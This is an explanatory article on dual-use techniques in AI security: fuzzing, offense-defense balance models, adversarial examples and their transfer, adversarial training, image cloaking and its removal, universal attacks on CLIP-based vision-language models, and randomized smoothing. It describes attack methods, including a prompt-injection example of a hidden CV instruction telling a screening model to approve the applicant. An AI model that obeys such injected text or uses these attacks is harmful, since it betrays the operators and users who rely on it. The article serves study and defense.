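# General-purpose AI techniques as tools for attack and for defense

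## What makes a technique useful to both attackers and defenders

A general-purpose technique is a method or ability that works across many tasks, models or targets without anyone rebuilding it for each. A program that attacks a single bug in one version of a web server is narrow, because it stops working once the server's owner installs the corrected version. A method for finding bugs in any software that reads input is general, and it remains useful after the bugs it finds are fixed. In artificial intelligence (AI), altering one photograph so that one image-recognition model mislabels it is a narrow trick, while a procedure that produces such alterations for many photographs and models is a general technique.

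A technique that isn't specific to one target is often useful to both attackers and defenders. A bug-finding program, for example, produces a list of bugs that can be used to repair the software or to break into it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, describes this as a dual-use dilemma. The methods that defenders need, such as automated discovery of software flaws, also underpin attackers' tools, so a restriction broad enough to hinder attackers can hinder defenders too. The report gives the example of an AI system that refuses every request about cybersecurity. It adds that operators in critical sectors need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they depend on it, while attackers do not.

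Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that people easily overstate the overlap between offensive and defensive techniques. Requiring a second login step or rewriting a program in a language that rules out memory errors helps only defenders, while weakening an encryption scheme helps only attackers. The overlap is mostly in finding weaknesses and testing whether they give a way in. Lohn therefore expects offense and defense to look more alike if that work becomes more central to security, and less alike if security becomes a contest between software agents that harden code and agents that try to slip weaknesses into it.

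### The two fields and their terms

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on models, which are programs whose behavior comes from training on data. Cybersecurity deals with attacks on ordinary software and networks.

Email spam filtering is an everyday example of adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) points out that spammers have tried for decades to get past automated filters. When a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through, the message is an adversarial input, meaning an input altered on purpose to make a model make a mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists cases with more at stake, including altered images that caused vision models to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. Attacks can be hard to distinguish from ordinary behavior. Musser and colleagues mention, for example, people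 whose sunglasses make them harder for a face-recognition system to identify.

A model stores the results of its training as weights, often billions of numbers. It computes features, or patterns, from each input and uses them to produce its output. Many systems now share a foundation model, a large model that one developer trains on broad data and others build on, so these systems may share weaknesses. Attacks and defenses can both transfer, meaning that they also work on models or tasks other than the ones they were developed on. The usual attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer meant it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that does this for most requests in a restricted domain.

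Developers defend models with adversarial training, in which they train the model on attacked inputs so that it resists similar ones. They can also add a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs for prohibited content, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the larger model's internal features. They also pay for red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

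The software update is the everyday example in cybersecurity. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organizations, notes that companies such as Microsoft and Adobe release repairs on "Patch Tuesday", and each customer then installs them on its own schedule. Each repair, or patch, removes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security rules. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses a definition that covers bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems as well as coding errors. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. A vulnerability is called a zero-day if it has no patch yet, and an n-day if its patch is public but not yet on every machine. Researchers use simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test attacks and defenses without harming anyone.

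### Access, success rates and adaptation

The result of any attack experiment depends on what the attacker can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives white-box attackers complete knowledge of a model: its weights, internal states, and gradients, which show how the output shifts with each small change to the input. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read what comes back. Some also receive the model's scores for each possible answer, so they can tell whether an attempt came close, while others see only the final answer. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to it.

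Researchers summarize results as an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. The two rates can differ widely for the same system. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, each independent of the last, an attacker who automates 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert review for the US government, describes the underlying asymmetry in networks, where defenders have to protect every asset at all times but attackers need to succeed only once.

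An attack's success rate also depends on whether the attacker knows the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses that knowledge to design an attack that defeats the defense. Security researchers have long assumed that attackers can do this and have ample computing power. Nasr and colleagues object that many tests of chatbot defenses instead replay a fixed collection of old attack prompts. A low success rate on those prompts is weak evidence that the defense will stop a new attacker.

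### Fuzzing, an older tool that both sides adopted

Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on inputs that its developers may not have expected, and watching for failures. The idea came from a stormy night when one of the researchers behind the first study had logged in to a workstation from home over a telephone line. Rain put stray characters on the line, and they crashed standard programs. For that study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) built a generator of random characters, which they called fuzz, and fed its output to 88 utility programs across seven versions of UNIX. On the versions they tested fully, between about a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or froze.

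They wanted to improve reliability, and they produced bug reports, fixes and a set of tools for others to use. They noticed that one of the bugs came from the same programming practice as a hole that the Internet worm, a self-spreading program, had used to break into computers in 1988. Other bugs, they wrote, might indicate future security holes, so the same test results that showed developers what to repair could also give an intruder leads.

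Fuzzing is useful to both attackers and defenders because it works the same way for a program's developer as for a stranger, and it does not require knowing what the program is for. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a general scheme in which a fuzzer selects its settings, generates inputs, runs the target on them, and checks whether the run broke a security rule. Early fuzzers simply checked for crashes. More elaborate fuzzers also use the results of each run, such as which parts of the code an input reached, to choose what to try next. Some fuzzers need the source code, which gives the developer an advantage when the code is secret.

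Manès and colleagues say that attackers routinely use fuzzing, and that this pushed defenders to adopt it so they could find flaws first. Adobe, Cisco, Google and Microsoft all made it part of their development process. Godefroid writes in *Fuzzing* that the technique has been mainstream in software security since the early 2000s and has exposed thousands of vulnerabilities in programs that read documents, images, network traffic and other complicated data.

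Developers have an advantage over outsiders because they have access to a program before its release. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) recommends fuzzing at that stage because it "denies malicious parties use of the very same tool". An attacker who fuzzes the released program will find much less if the developer has already fixed the bugs that fuzzing can reveal.

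Fuzzing helps defenders only if someone repairs the bugs it finds. *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) repeated the UNIX experiment after five years and reported that a "distressingly large number" of utilities still crashed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software since 2016, but Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that more findings mean more work for the maintainers who have to develop the fixes. Attackers and defenders can find the same crashes by fuzzing, but an attacker needs only one that leads to a working exploit, while defenders need a patch for every dangerous one and users who install it. The same imbalance applies to AI models that discover vulnerabilities.

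### Three meanings of keeping pace

Lohn finds the phrase "offense-defense balance" applied to the likelihood of conflict, spending, damage, coercive power and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords, and doubts that a single definition is feasible or desirable. Three narrower meanings are more useful for judging whether general defenses keep pace with general attacks, because researchers can measure each, at least in principle.

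One way to define the offense-defense balance is by cost, comparing how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to prevent it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) quote a standard illustration, in which a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defense. They generalize this as the ratio R = D/A, where D is the defender's investment and A is the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a chosen degree of success. A higher R means an easier attack. In the illustration, R is 1/3. If the defender doubles its spending to $2 million and the attacker now needs $6 million, R stays the same. If the attacker needs only $4 million, R rises to 1/2, and the defender gets less protection per dollar. Real figures are hard to find, and Lohn notes that published cost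 estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude.

Keeping pace can also mean that a defense holds against attacks its designers never saw. The natural measure is the success rate of new attacks, especially adaptive ones. Cryptographers can sometimes go beyond measurement and prove that a scheme is secure, under stated conditions, against every attacker within certain limits. NIST observes that widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Developers adopt most defenses for models because the defenses appear to work, and a new attack can show that they don't.

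The remaining meaning is that fixes reach users before exploits do. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models part of this as a race to discover a flaw. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the defender moves first, by investing in testing and repair. An attacker who puts in effort a, with a discovery rate r per unit of effort, finds and exploits the flaw after a random time that averages 1/(ra). The defender's testing finds it at a rate m. If the two searches are independent and both rates stay constant, the attacker finds the flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m). A defender who searches three times as fast as the attacker therefore loses one race in four. In the model, speed can also deter attacks, because an exploit that is technically possible may not be worth pursuing if the defender will probably find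 the flaw first or repair the damage soon after a break-in.

Outside the model, a defender who finds a flaw first still has more work to do. The National Academies review therefore predicts that AI will favor attackers in the near term. AI can readily shorten the work of discovering a flaw and writing an exploit, but not the work of checking alerts, coordinating teams and maintaining systems. Over a longer period, the review predicts that defenders may gain a structural advantage because they can see their own systems in a way that attackers cannot. Both predictions are expert judgments rather than measurements.

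A defender can do well on one of these measures, such as time, and badly on another, such as cost. For example, a company might stay a day ahead of one attacker but need a hundred engineers to do it.

### Flaws that a patch removes and flaws that it does not

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the flaw's impact but leaves the code in place. Software flaws can often be fixed, but weaknesses in a trained model can usually only be mitigated because they are spread through its weights.

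Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form on a badly written site, and the database executes it as a command. Developers can stop this with parameterized queries, which keep the user's text separate from the command so that the database never treats it as an instruction. Prompt injection is the corresponding attack on a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the employer's screening model to approve it. The model receives the employer's instructions and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never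 have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

According to Musser and colleagues, a model's vulnerabilities generally arise from a complex interaction between its training data and training algorithm, so a developer has no faulty line of code to delete. Retraining may be expensive, may make the model worse on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible. *Adversarial Machine Learning* found it unclear how a developer who retrains could show that the "patched" model performs as well as the old one without sharing its vulnerabilities. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after attackers corrupted it by feeding it bad data.

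If this difference is as fundamental as it looks, general tools should help defenders more in software than in models. Defenders can remove a flaw they find in a program, but the next attack may get around their mitigation for a weakness in a model.

This contrast has exceptions. SQL injection dates from the 1990s and, by David C's account, peaked around 2010, after years of breaches that a known remedy could have prevented. Some model weaknesses are short-lived. Musser and colleagues point out that when a company keeps retraining a model on new data, an attack on one version may fail on the next, and so may a mitigation. Developers can also limit the damage with ordinary software around the model. David C endorses the rule that a model processing material from an outsider should have no more privileges than the outsider has. Under this rule, an assistant would have no access to private files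 while reading email from strangers. The hidden instruction might still work on the model, but the attacker would gain very little.

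## Altered images that fool many models, and their use as protection

A digital image is a list of numbers that record how bright each color is at each point. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, turns that list into a score for each possible label, such as "stop sign" or "yield sign". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. An attacker with white-box access can use the same calculation to raise the loss, by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image instead.

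The attacker tries to make the model's error as large as possible while a person still sees the same picture. Without a limit on the change, the attacker could replace a stop sign with a yield sign, but that would change the correct answer too. For an image x with correct label y, and a model with weights θ and loss L, the attacker chooses the change δ that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y) while changing no pixel value by more than a small amount ε. Experiments on photographs often set ε to 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This limit is only a rough stand-in for human perception, because tilting a photograph by a few degrees exceeds it even though the photograph still plainly shows the same thing.

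### How tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model, the simplest kind, to explain why such small changes matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. An attacker can increase the score by raising every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every input that has a negative weight by ε. Every change increases the score, so if there are n inputs and the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by εmn.

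Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs, each weight is either 1 or −1, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. An aligned change, which moves each input in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the score by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If the attacker picks each direction at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by only 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3. With 100,000 inputs, closer to the size of a small photograph, the aligned change shifts the score by 1,000 and the random one typically by about 3.

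Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. This suggested a fast attack, which computes the gradient of the loss and moves each number in the image by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong. People could still read the digits, although ε was large, at a quarter of the range from black to white.

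### One altered image, several models

Adversarial images are a bigger problem because many of them also fool models that the attacker has not studied, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They split 60,000 MNIST digits into two halves, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half, and trained a third network on the second half. They then altered test images just enough to fool the first network every time. The second network misread 26.2% of these images. The third, which shared no training images with the first, misread 5.9%. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of about 2.5%, so the effect was real but modest. When they increased the size of the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the second and third networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for random noise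 stayed below 3%.

Transfer lets an attacker target a model without seeing its weights. Papernot, Jha and colleagues demonstrated this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) by attacking a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically and hosted online. They could only send it images and read back labels, which they used to train a substitute model that imitated the target. They generated further queries in the directions where the substitute's output was changing most. They then computed adversarial images on the substitute, whose weights they knew, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of them. With simpler substitutes, the rate was 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

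The substitute did not have to be accurate. One began with 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and it classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, yet 78.72% of the images computed on it fooled MetaMind's model. The attack worked because the two models had similar boundaries between classes. It also got past defenses that make a model's gradients useless to an attacker, because the attacker takes the gradients from the substitute. The researchers had trained all the target models through their own accounts, and they told the companies about the attack. The digit images needed visible changes, so the result is better evidence that black-box attacks are possible than that they would easily go unnoticed.

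*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the finding beyond neural networks. Neural networks and logistic regression, a much older linear method, could each stand in for every other kind of model in the study except decision trees.

All of these attacks computed a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would work on most images. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of photographs one by one. Whenever the current change fails to alter the label the network gives a photograph, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit. For each of six networks, they computed a change from 10,000 photographs and tested it on 50,000 new ones. With a limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, it altered the labels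 of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new photographs, depending on the network. For one network, a change computed from only 500 photographs, too few to include one from each of the 1,000 classes, still altered more than 30% of the labels.

A universal change computed for one network also altered between 39% and 74% of labels when applied to other networks. An attacker could therefore compute one pattern in advance and add it to any image, without knowing the image or the target model. Many altered images received the same few labels, so the researchers suggested that these labels cover unusually large regions of the space of possible images. Retraining one network on images with universal changes helped only a little. A newly computed change still altered 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%.

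### Why the same change works on different models

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear account to explain transfer. They argued that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with the weights of one will roughly line up with those of another. Papernot and colleagues supported this by finding that the gradients of their substitutes were correlated with those of the targets. Later evidence weakens the assumption that networks behave linearly around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where a network's behavior switches from one linear piece to another. It found many such switches between an image and its adversarial version, and more in the direction of the fast attack than in random directions. The original explanation for why the fast attack works is therefore at best incomplete.

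Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced the cause to the data. Training favors any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. For a task with two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f of an image x useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to point to the correct label. The feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. The shape of a dog's ears might be a robust feature. A faint texture common in photographs of dogs might be useful but not robust, because an attacker can erase or reverse it without anyone noticing.

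To test whether such non-robust features exist, they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a normally trained classifier. For a photograph of a dog, they picked a random class, such as "cat", and altered the photograph slightly until the classifier labeled it a cat. They changed its label in the dataset to "cat", although a person would still see a dog. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new model from scratch on only the altered photographs and their new labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

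To a person, the labels in the new training set look random, and a model that learned only from what people can see should score about 10%, the rate for guessing. The new model scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a model trained normally. In a harder version, the researchers assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, labeling every dog a cat, for example. A model that relied on visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats, yet a model trained on this version still scored 43.7%. The alterations that had fooled the first classifier must therefore have contained patterns that also help to identify real cats.

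If the patterns are in the data, any model trained on similar data is likely to learn them, and a change that manipulates them will fool every model that has learned them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five kinds of network on the photographs they had altered using one classifier. The kinds that learned the most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the classifier's adversarial images.

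Some objections concern how much the experiment explains. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial images that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful, so at least some adversarial images are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and note that it fits their account of transfer. Gabriel Goh showed that in the version with random labels, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alterations had accidentally strengthened. This objection is weaker against the fixed-rule version, where visible features mislead the model.

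Other critics question whether the features are real. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reexamined them across several ways of training a model and found them much less useful to models that learn without labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, discusses whether they are artifacts or aspects of the world that people are too limited to perceive. It also cites experiments in which people guessed the labels that machines had assigned to certain adversarial images more often than chance, so people may be able to see some of what the models detect. Whether the features are real matters little to an attacker, because transfer requires only that different models learn the same ones. Systems built on the same foundation model are especially likely to do so.

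### Training a model on the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues also used their fast attack for adversarial training, which cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%. This fits the linear example, in which random changes mostly cancel out.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula:

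min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and E is the average over all images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even the worst allowed change does little damage. In practice, the training program repeatedly computes an adversarial version of each training image for the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify those versions correctly.

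If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented. But no practical method is certain to find the worst change, so the defense is only as good as the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, with larger values of ε, networks trained against the one-step fast attack learned to handle it but had no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps, so they trained against the stronger attack. To check whether it was missing more harmful changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the resulting losses were nearly all alike. This is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better.

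On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, their best network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. A similar network with normal training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the protection lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight percentage points. The protection was much more effective against transfer attacks, with the network still classifying about 86% of images correctly when the alterations were computed on a normally trained copy. Small networks could not both classify unaltered images well and resist attacks, and some gave every image the same label.

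RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defenses of this kind, tests image classifiers with a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks and invites researchers to submit stronger adaptive attacks. In 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page that tracks benchmark results, puts the best accuracy under attack at 71.1% for CIFAR-10 and the same limit of 8. The page lists only three models, so RobustBench itself may include a higher score. The 71.1% model dates from 2023, and its developers trained it with 50 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.27% of unaltered images correctly, according to an older copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*. An attacker can therefore still make it misclassify about 22 more of every 100 images with changes that are hard to see, on a task with only ten classes. The score also applies only to changes within the limit. When Mądry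 and colleagues tested their digit classifier on changes slightly larger than those in its training, its accuracy dropped sharply.

### Cloaking photographs and artwork

People who don't want their pictures used in someone else's model can protect them with the same technique that attackers use. Image cloaking alters a picture before it is published so that a model trained on it learns something false. Fawkes, which academic researchers released in July 2020, does this for faces. A typical face recognition service collects labeled photographs from the web, computes features from each, and identifies a new photograph by finding the stored one with the most similar features. Fawkes changes the photographs a user posts so that their features no longer match the user's real face. If the service has only cloaked photographs of the user, an ordinary security camera picture of them should have no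 close match under their name. Since the user cannot see the service's model, Fawkes computes the change on other face recognition models and relies on it also working on the service's model.

Glaze uses altered images to protect an artist's style. Anyone can train an image generator a little further on a few works by one artist and produce new pictures in that artist's style. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze selects a different style, neither too close to the artist's own nor too far from it, and makes a version of the artwork in that style. It then alters the original so that its features move toward those of the restyled version, while keeping the visible difference below a limit that the artist sets. Nightshade, a related tool, is meant to damage the generator. A model that trains on enough of Nightshade's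 altered images learns to connect a word such as "dog" with pictures of something else.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested two face-cloaking tools, Fawkes and LowKey, on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Against a standard model, cloaking raised the error rate for a user from 8% to between 55% and 77%. They then took the role of a facial recognition service that knew about the tools. Because both tools were public, the researchers could cloak photographs of other people and train a model to treat the cloaked and uncloaked versions as the same person. This model's error rate for users with cloaked photographs was no higher than for the average user.

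Even a service that knew nothing about cloaking could defeat it by adopting a better model later. Fawkes failed against a face recognition model that appeared eight months after its release. An April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted but also failed against newer ones. LowKey held up better, but not against a model that the researchers had adapted from CLIP, a general-purpose image model from OpenAI. They saw the same pattern with ordinary photographs, where adversarial images computed on leading classifiers from 2015 transferred well to other models of that period but hardly at all to later ones. The early experiments on transfer had compared models of about the same age, but a cloak has to work against models that don't exist yet.

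### A published picture cannot be updated

In the usual attack on a classifier, the developer releases a model, and the attacker then designs an image to fool it. With cloaking, the person who publishes the picture goes first, and whoever trains a model on it can choose the method later, with full knowledge of the cloak. Unlike a software developer, who can patch a released program, an artist cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

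Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this rules out an arms race in which cloaks improve to keep up with better models. A service that finds a way around an old cloak can build its model from old pictures and ignore new ones, because a person's face changes slowly. In one test, a model failed to recognize a user every time when all the user's photographs carried the stronger update to the Fawkes cloak, but only 6% of the time when half carried the original cloak instead. A single uncloaked photograph also weakened the protection considerably. Most people already have some online, so a service could use only pictures from before the first cloaking tools. A tool that gave each user a different secret cloak might be harder to train against, but nobody had built one, and it would not protect against a service that waits. The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs, which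 probably made recognition easier than it is in practice, but the argument about timing does not depend on this. The researchers concluded that people who want protection need legislation.

The evidence on artistic style is similar, though harder to collect because judging style is partly a matter of taste. Glaze's developers had dismissed an earlier attempt to remove its cloaks, saying that it was evaluated with automated scores and worked poorly for contemporary artists. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, therefore asked people to judge. They tested Glaze and two other tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. Participants saw pairs of imitations, one from a model trained on cloaked art and one from a model trained on the unprotected originals, and chose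 the better one. They would choose the imitation based on cloaked art 50% of the time if cloaking had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

The most effective way around the cloaks used only common image-processing tools that predated them. With this method, the median rate was above 40% for each of the three cloaking tools, and contemporary artists fared about the same as historical ones. Glaze often failed even when nobody was trying to defeat it. Participants preferred 30% of the imitations from a model trained with a standard public program, whereas the developers' evaluation implied at most 10%. The two evaluations used slightly different training programs, and artists cannot control which one an imitator picks.

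These results are averages over ten artists, and some artists had much better protection than others. The judges were online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Cloaking may still stop an imitator who makes no effort to get around it. Glaze's developers responded to the study with version 2.1, which targets the methods it tested. But the update does not protect art that was already online, and it may leave artists worse off if they publish work they would otherwise have kept private.

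Later work has made removal more general. LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues presented in 2025, exploits patterns that recur in Glaze's alterations from image to image. A model can learn these patterns, reconstruct the alteration and remove it. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compares ordinary image-editing models with purpose-built removal methods, including one for Mist, and concludes that the ordinary models are enough. If that is right, every improvement in general image models makes artists' protections easier to remove, even if the developers know nothing about cloaking.

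*FeatMark* (2026) adds a hidden watermark to the cloak that should reappear in the output of any model trained on the picture. An artist could then use the watermark as evidence of copying, even if the cloak failed to prevent it. The method includes a step to keep the watermark from depending too closely on one model. But the artist must choose the watermark before publishing, and an imitator can look for ways to remove it at any time afterward.

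## Shared features of foundation models as a weak point and as a safeguard

An image cloak depends on different models responding to the same patterns. Products built on one foundation model do this automatically because they contain copies of its weights. Training an image model from scratch takes an enormous number of images and a lot of computing power, so developers often start from one that someone else has released.

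OpenAI's CLIP, which also appeared in the tests of face cloaks, is a common choice. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a model that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its features. Training adjusts both encoders so that a picture's features are similar to those of its own caption but not to those of other pictures' captions. This lets CLIP sort images into categories it was not trained to recognize, which is called zero-shot classification. To tell dogs from cats, a program compares the picture's features with those of the phrases "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the phrase with the closer match.

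Developers also connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model to make a vision-language model, which can describe pictures and answer questions about them. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) lists Flamingo, LLaVA, BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4 as models built this way. The language model receives only the encoder's features, not the picture itself. If an attacker alters a picture so that its features describe something else, the language model will answer about that instead. The attacker doesn't need to know which language model the product uses, and the developer can't remove the weakness by improving the language model alone.

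### One altered pattern against many products

Huang and colleagues tested how far this inherited weakness extends. They added a single universal change to every test image, moving no pixel value by more than 12 on the 0–255 scale, and varied the images, models and tasks. The images came from 12 collections, including food, cars and traffic signs. They attacked nine CLIP-type encoders from several developers and four vision-language models. They had used none of the target encoders to compute the change, so this was a black-box attack.

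Because the tasks are scored differently, the researchers defined the attack success rate as the share of its normal score that a model loses. An attack that cuts an encoder's accuracy from 80% to 20% has a success rate of 75%.

| Task | Targets | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, eight datasets | Nine encoders | 75.6% on average |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | Nine encoders | 71.8% on average |
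| Finding the right picture for a caption | Nine encoders | 65.8% on average |
| Writing captions (MSCOCO) | Four vision-language models | 28.6% to 64.1% |
| Answering general-knowledge questions about pictures (OK-VQA) | Four vision-language models | 17.6% to 53.7% |
| Answering blind people's questions about their own photographs (VizWiz) | Four vision-language models | 4.0% to 67.3% |

The best earlier universal change averaged 51.6% on the classification datasets. The new one rose from 69.2% with a pool of 16 public encoders to 75.6% with 64, so each newly released encoder may make attacks on the others slightly easier. The damage to complete products was smaller and varied much more. On the photographs taken by blind people, BLIP2 lost two-thirds of its score and MiniGPT-4 lost almost nothing. Huang and colleagues also made changes that steered vision-language models toward a description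 the researchers had chosen, which is more dangerous than a random error.

The patterns support the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial images exploit features in the training data. Many look to people like buildings mixed with nonsense lettering, but CLIP encoders associate them with unrelated things, such as cheese. Encoders trained on satellite and aerial pictures produced patterns that look like such pictures.

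*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) separates the encoder's effect on attack transfer from the language model's by comparing versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, some with the same language model. Whether an adversarial image made for one version fooled another depended largely on the encoders. Sharing a language model made little difference, and transfer between different groups of encoders was limited. This is good evidence that products inherit the weakness through the encoder, and that a product with an unusual encoder is somewhat safer.

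Other results conflict on how serious the threat is to commercial products. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that existing attacks on encoders transfer poorly across a mixed set of open and commercial vision-language models. However, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that made commercial models such as ChatGPT-4o describe false content of the attacker's choice more than 90% of the time. Success evidently depends on the attack and the models, so a developer can't rely on poor transfer for protection.

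Products can inherit protection in the same way. Xia and colleagues cite several studies in which an adversarially trained version of CLIP made the vision-language models built on it more robust. One developer can do this expensive training and many others can use the result. But Huang and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders were still vulnerable to kinds of change their training had not covered, such as a conspicuous patch on part of the picture.

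### A guarantee built from public models

Randomized smoothing can guarantee that no sufficiently small change to a picture will alter a model's answer. The defense makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them, and returns the label that gets the most votes. The noise is much larger than the adversarial change, so the noisy copies of an altered picture are statistically almost the same as those of the original, and the votes can't differ much.

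Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much they can differ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the votes that is greater than half, no change smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so a share p of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its center. For p = 0.9 this is about 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With the same σ, the radius would be 1.16 for p = 0.99 and 0.13 for p = 0.6.

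The proof shows that, among all classifiers that give the winning label a share p of the votes, the easiest to fool is one with a flat boundary between the two labels, at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the picture a distance r toward that boundary, the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example, a change of 0.5 leaves at least 61% of the votes, and a change of 0.64 leaves exactly half. Every other classifier with the same vote share does at least as well. The proof therefore assumes nothing about how the classifier works, and the method applies to models of any size or design.

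Ordinary classifiers, however, are bad at recognizing noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on noisy images, which reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of these classifiers labeled 67% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5, the share of pictures it labeled correctly with a guarantee out to that distance, was 49%.

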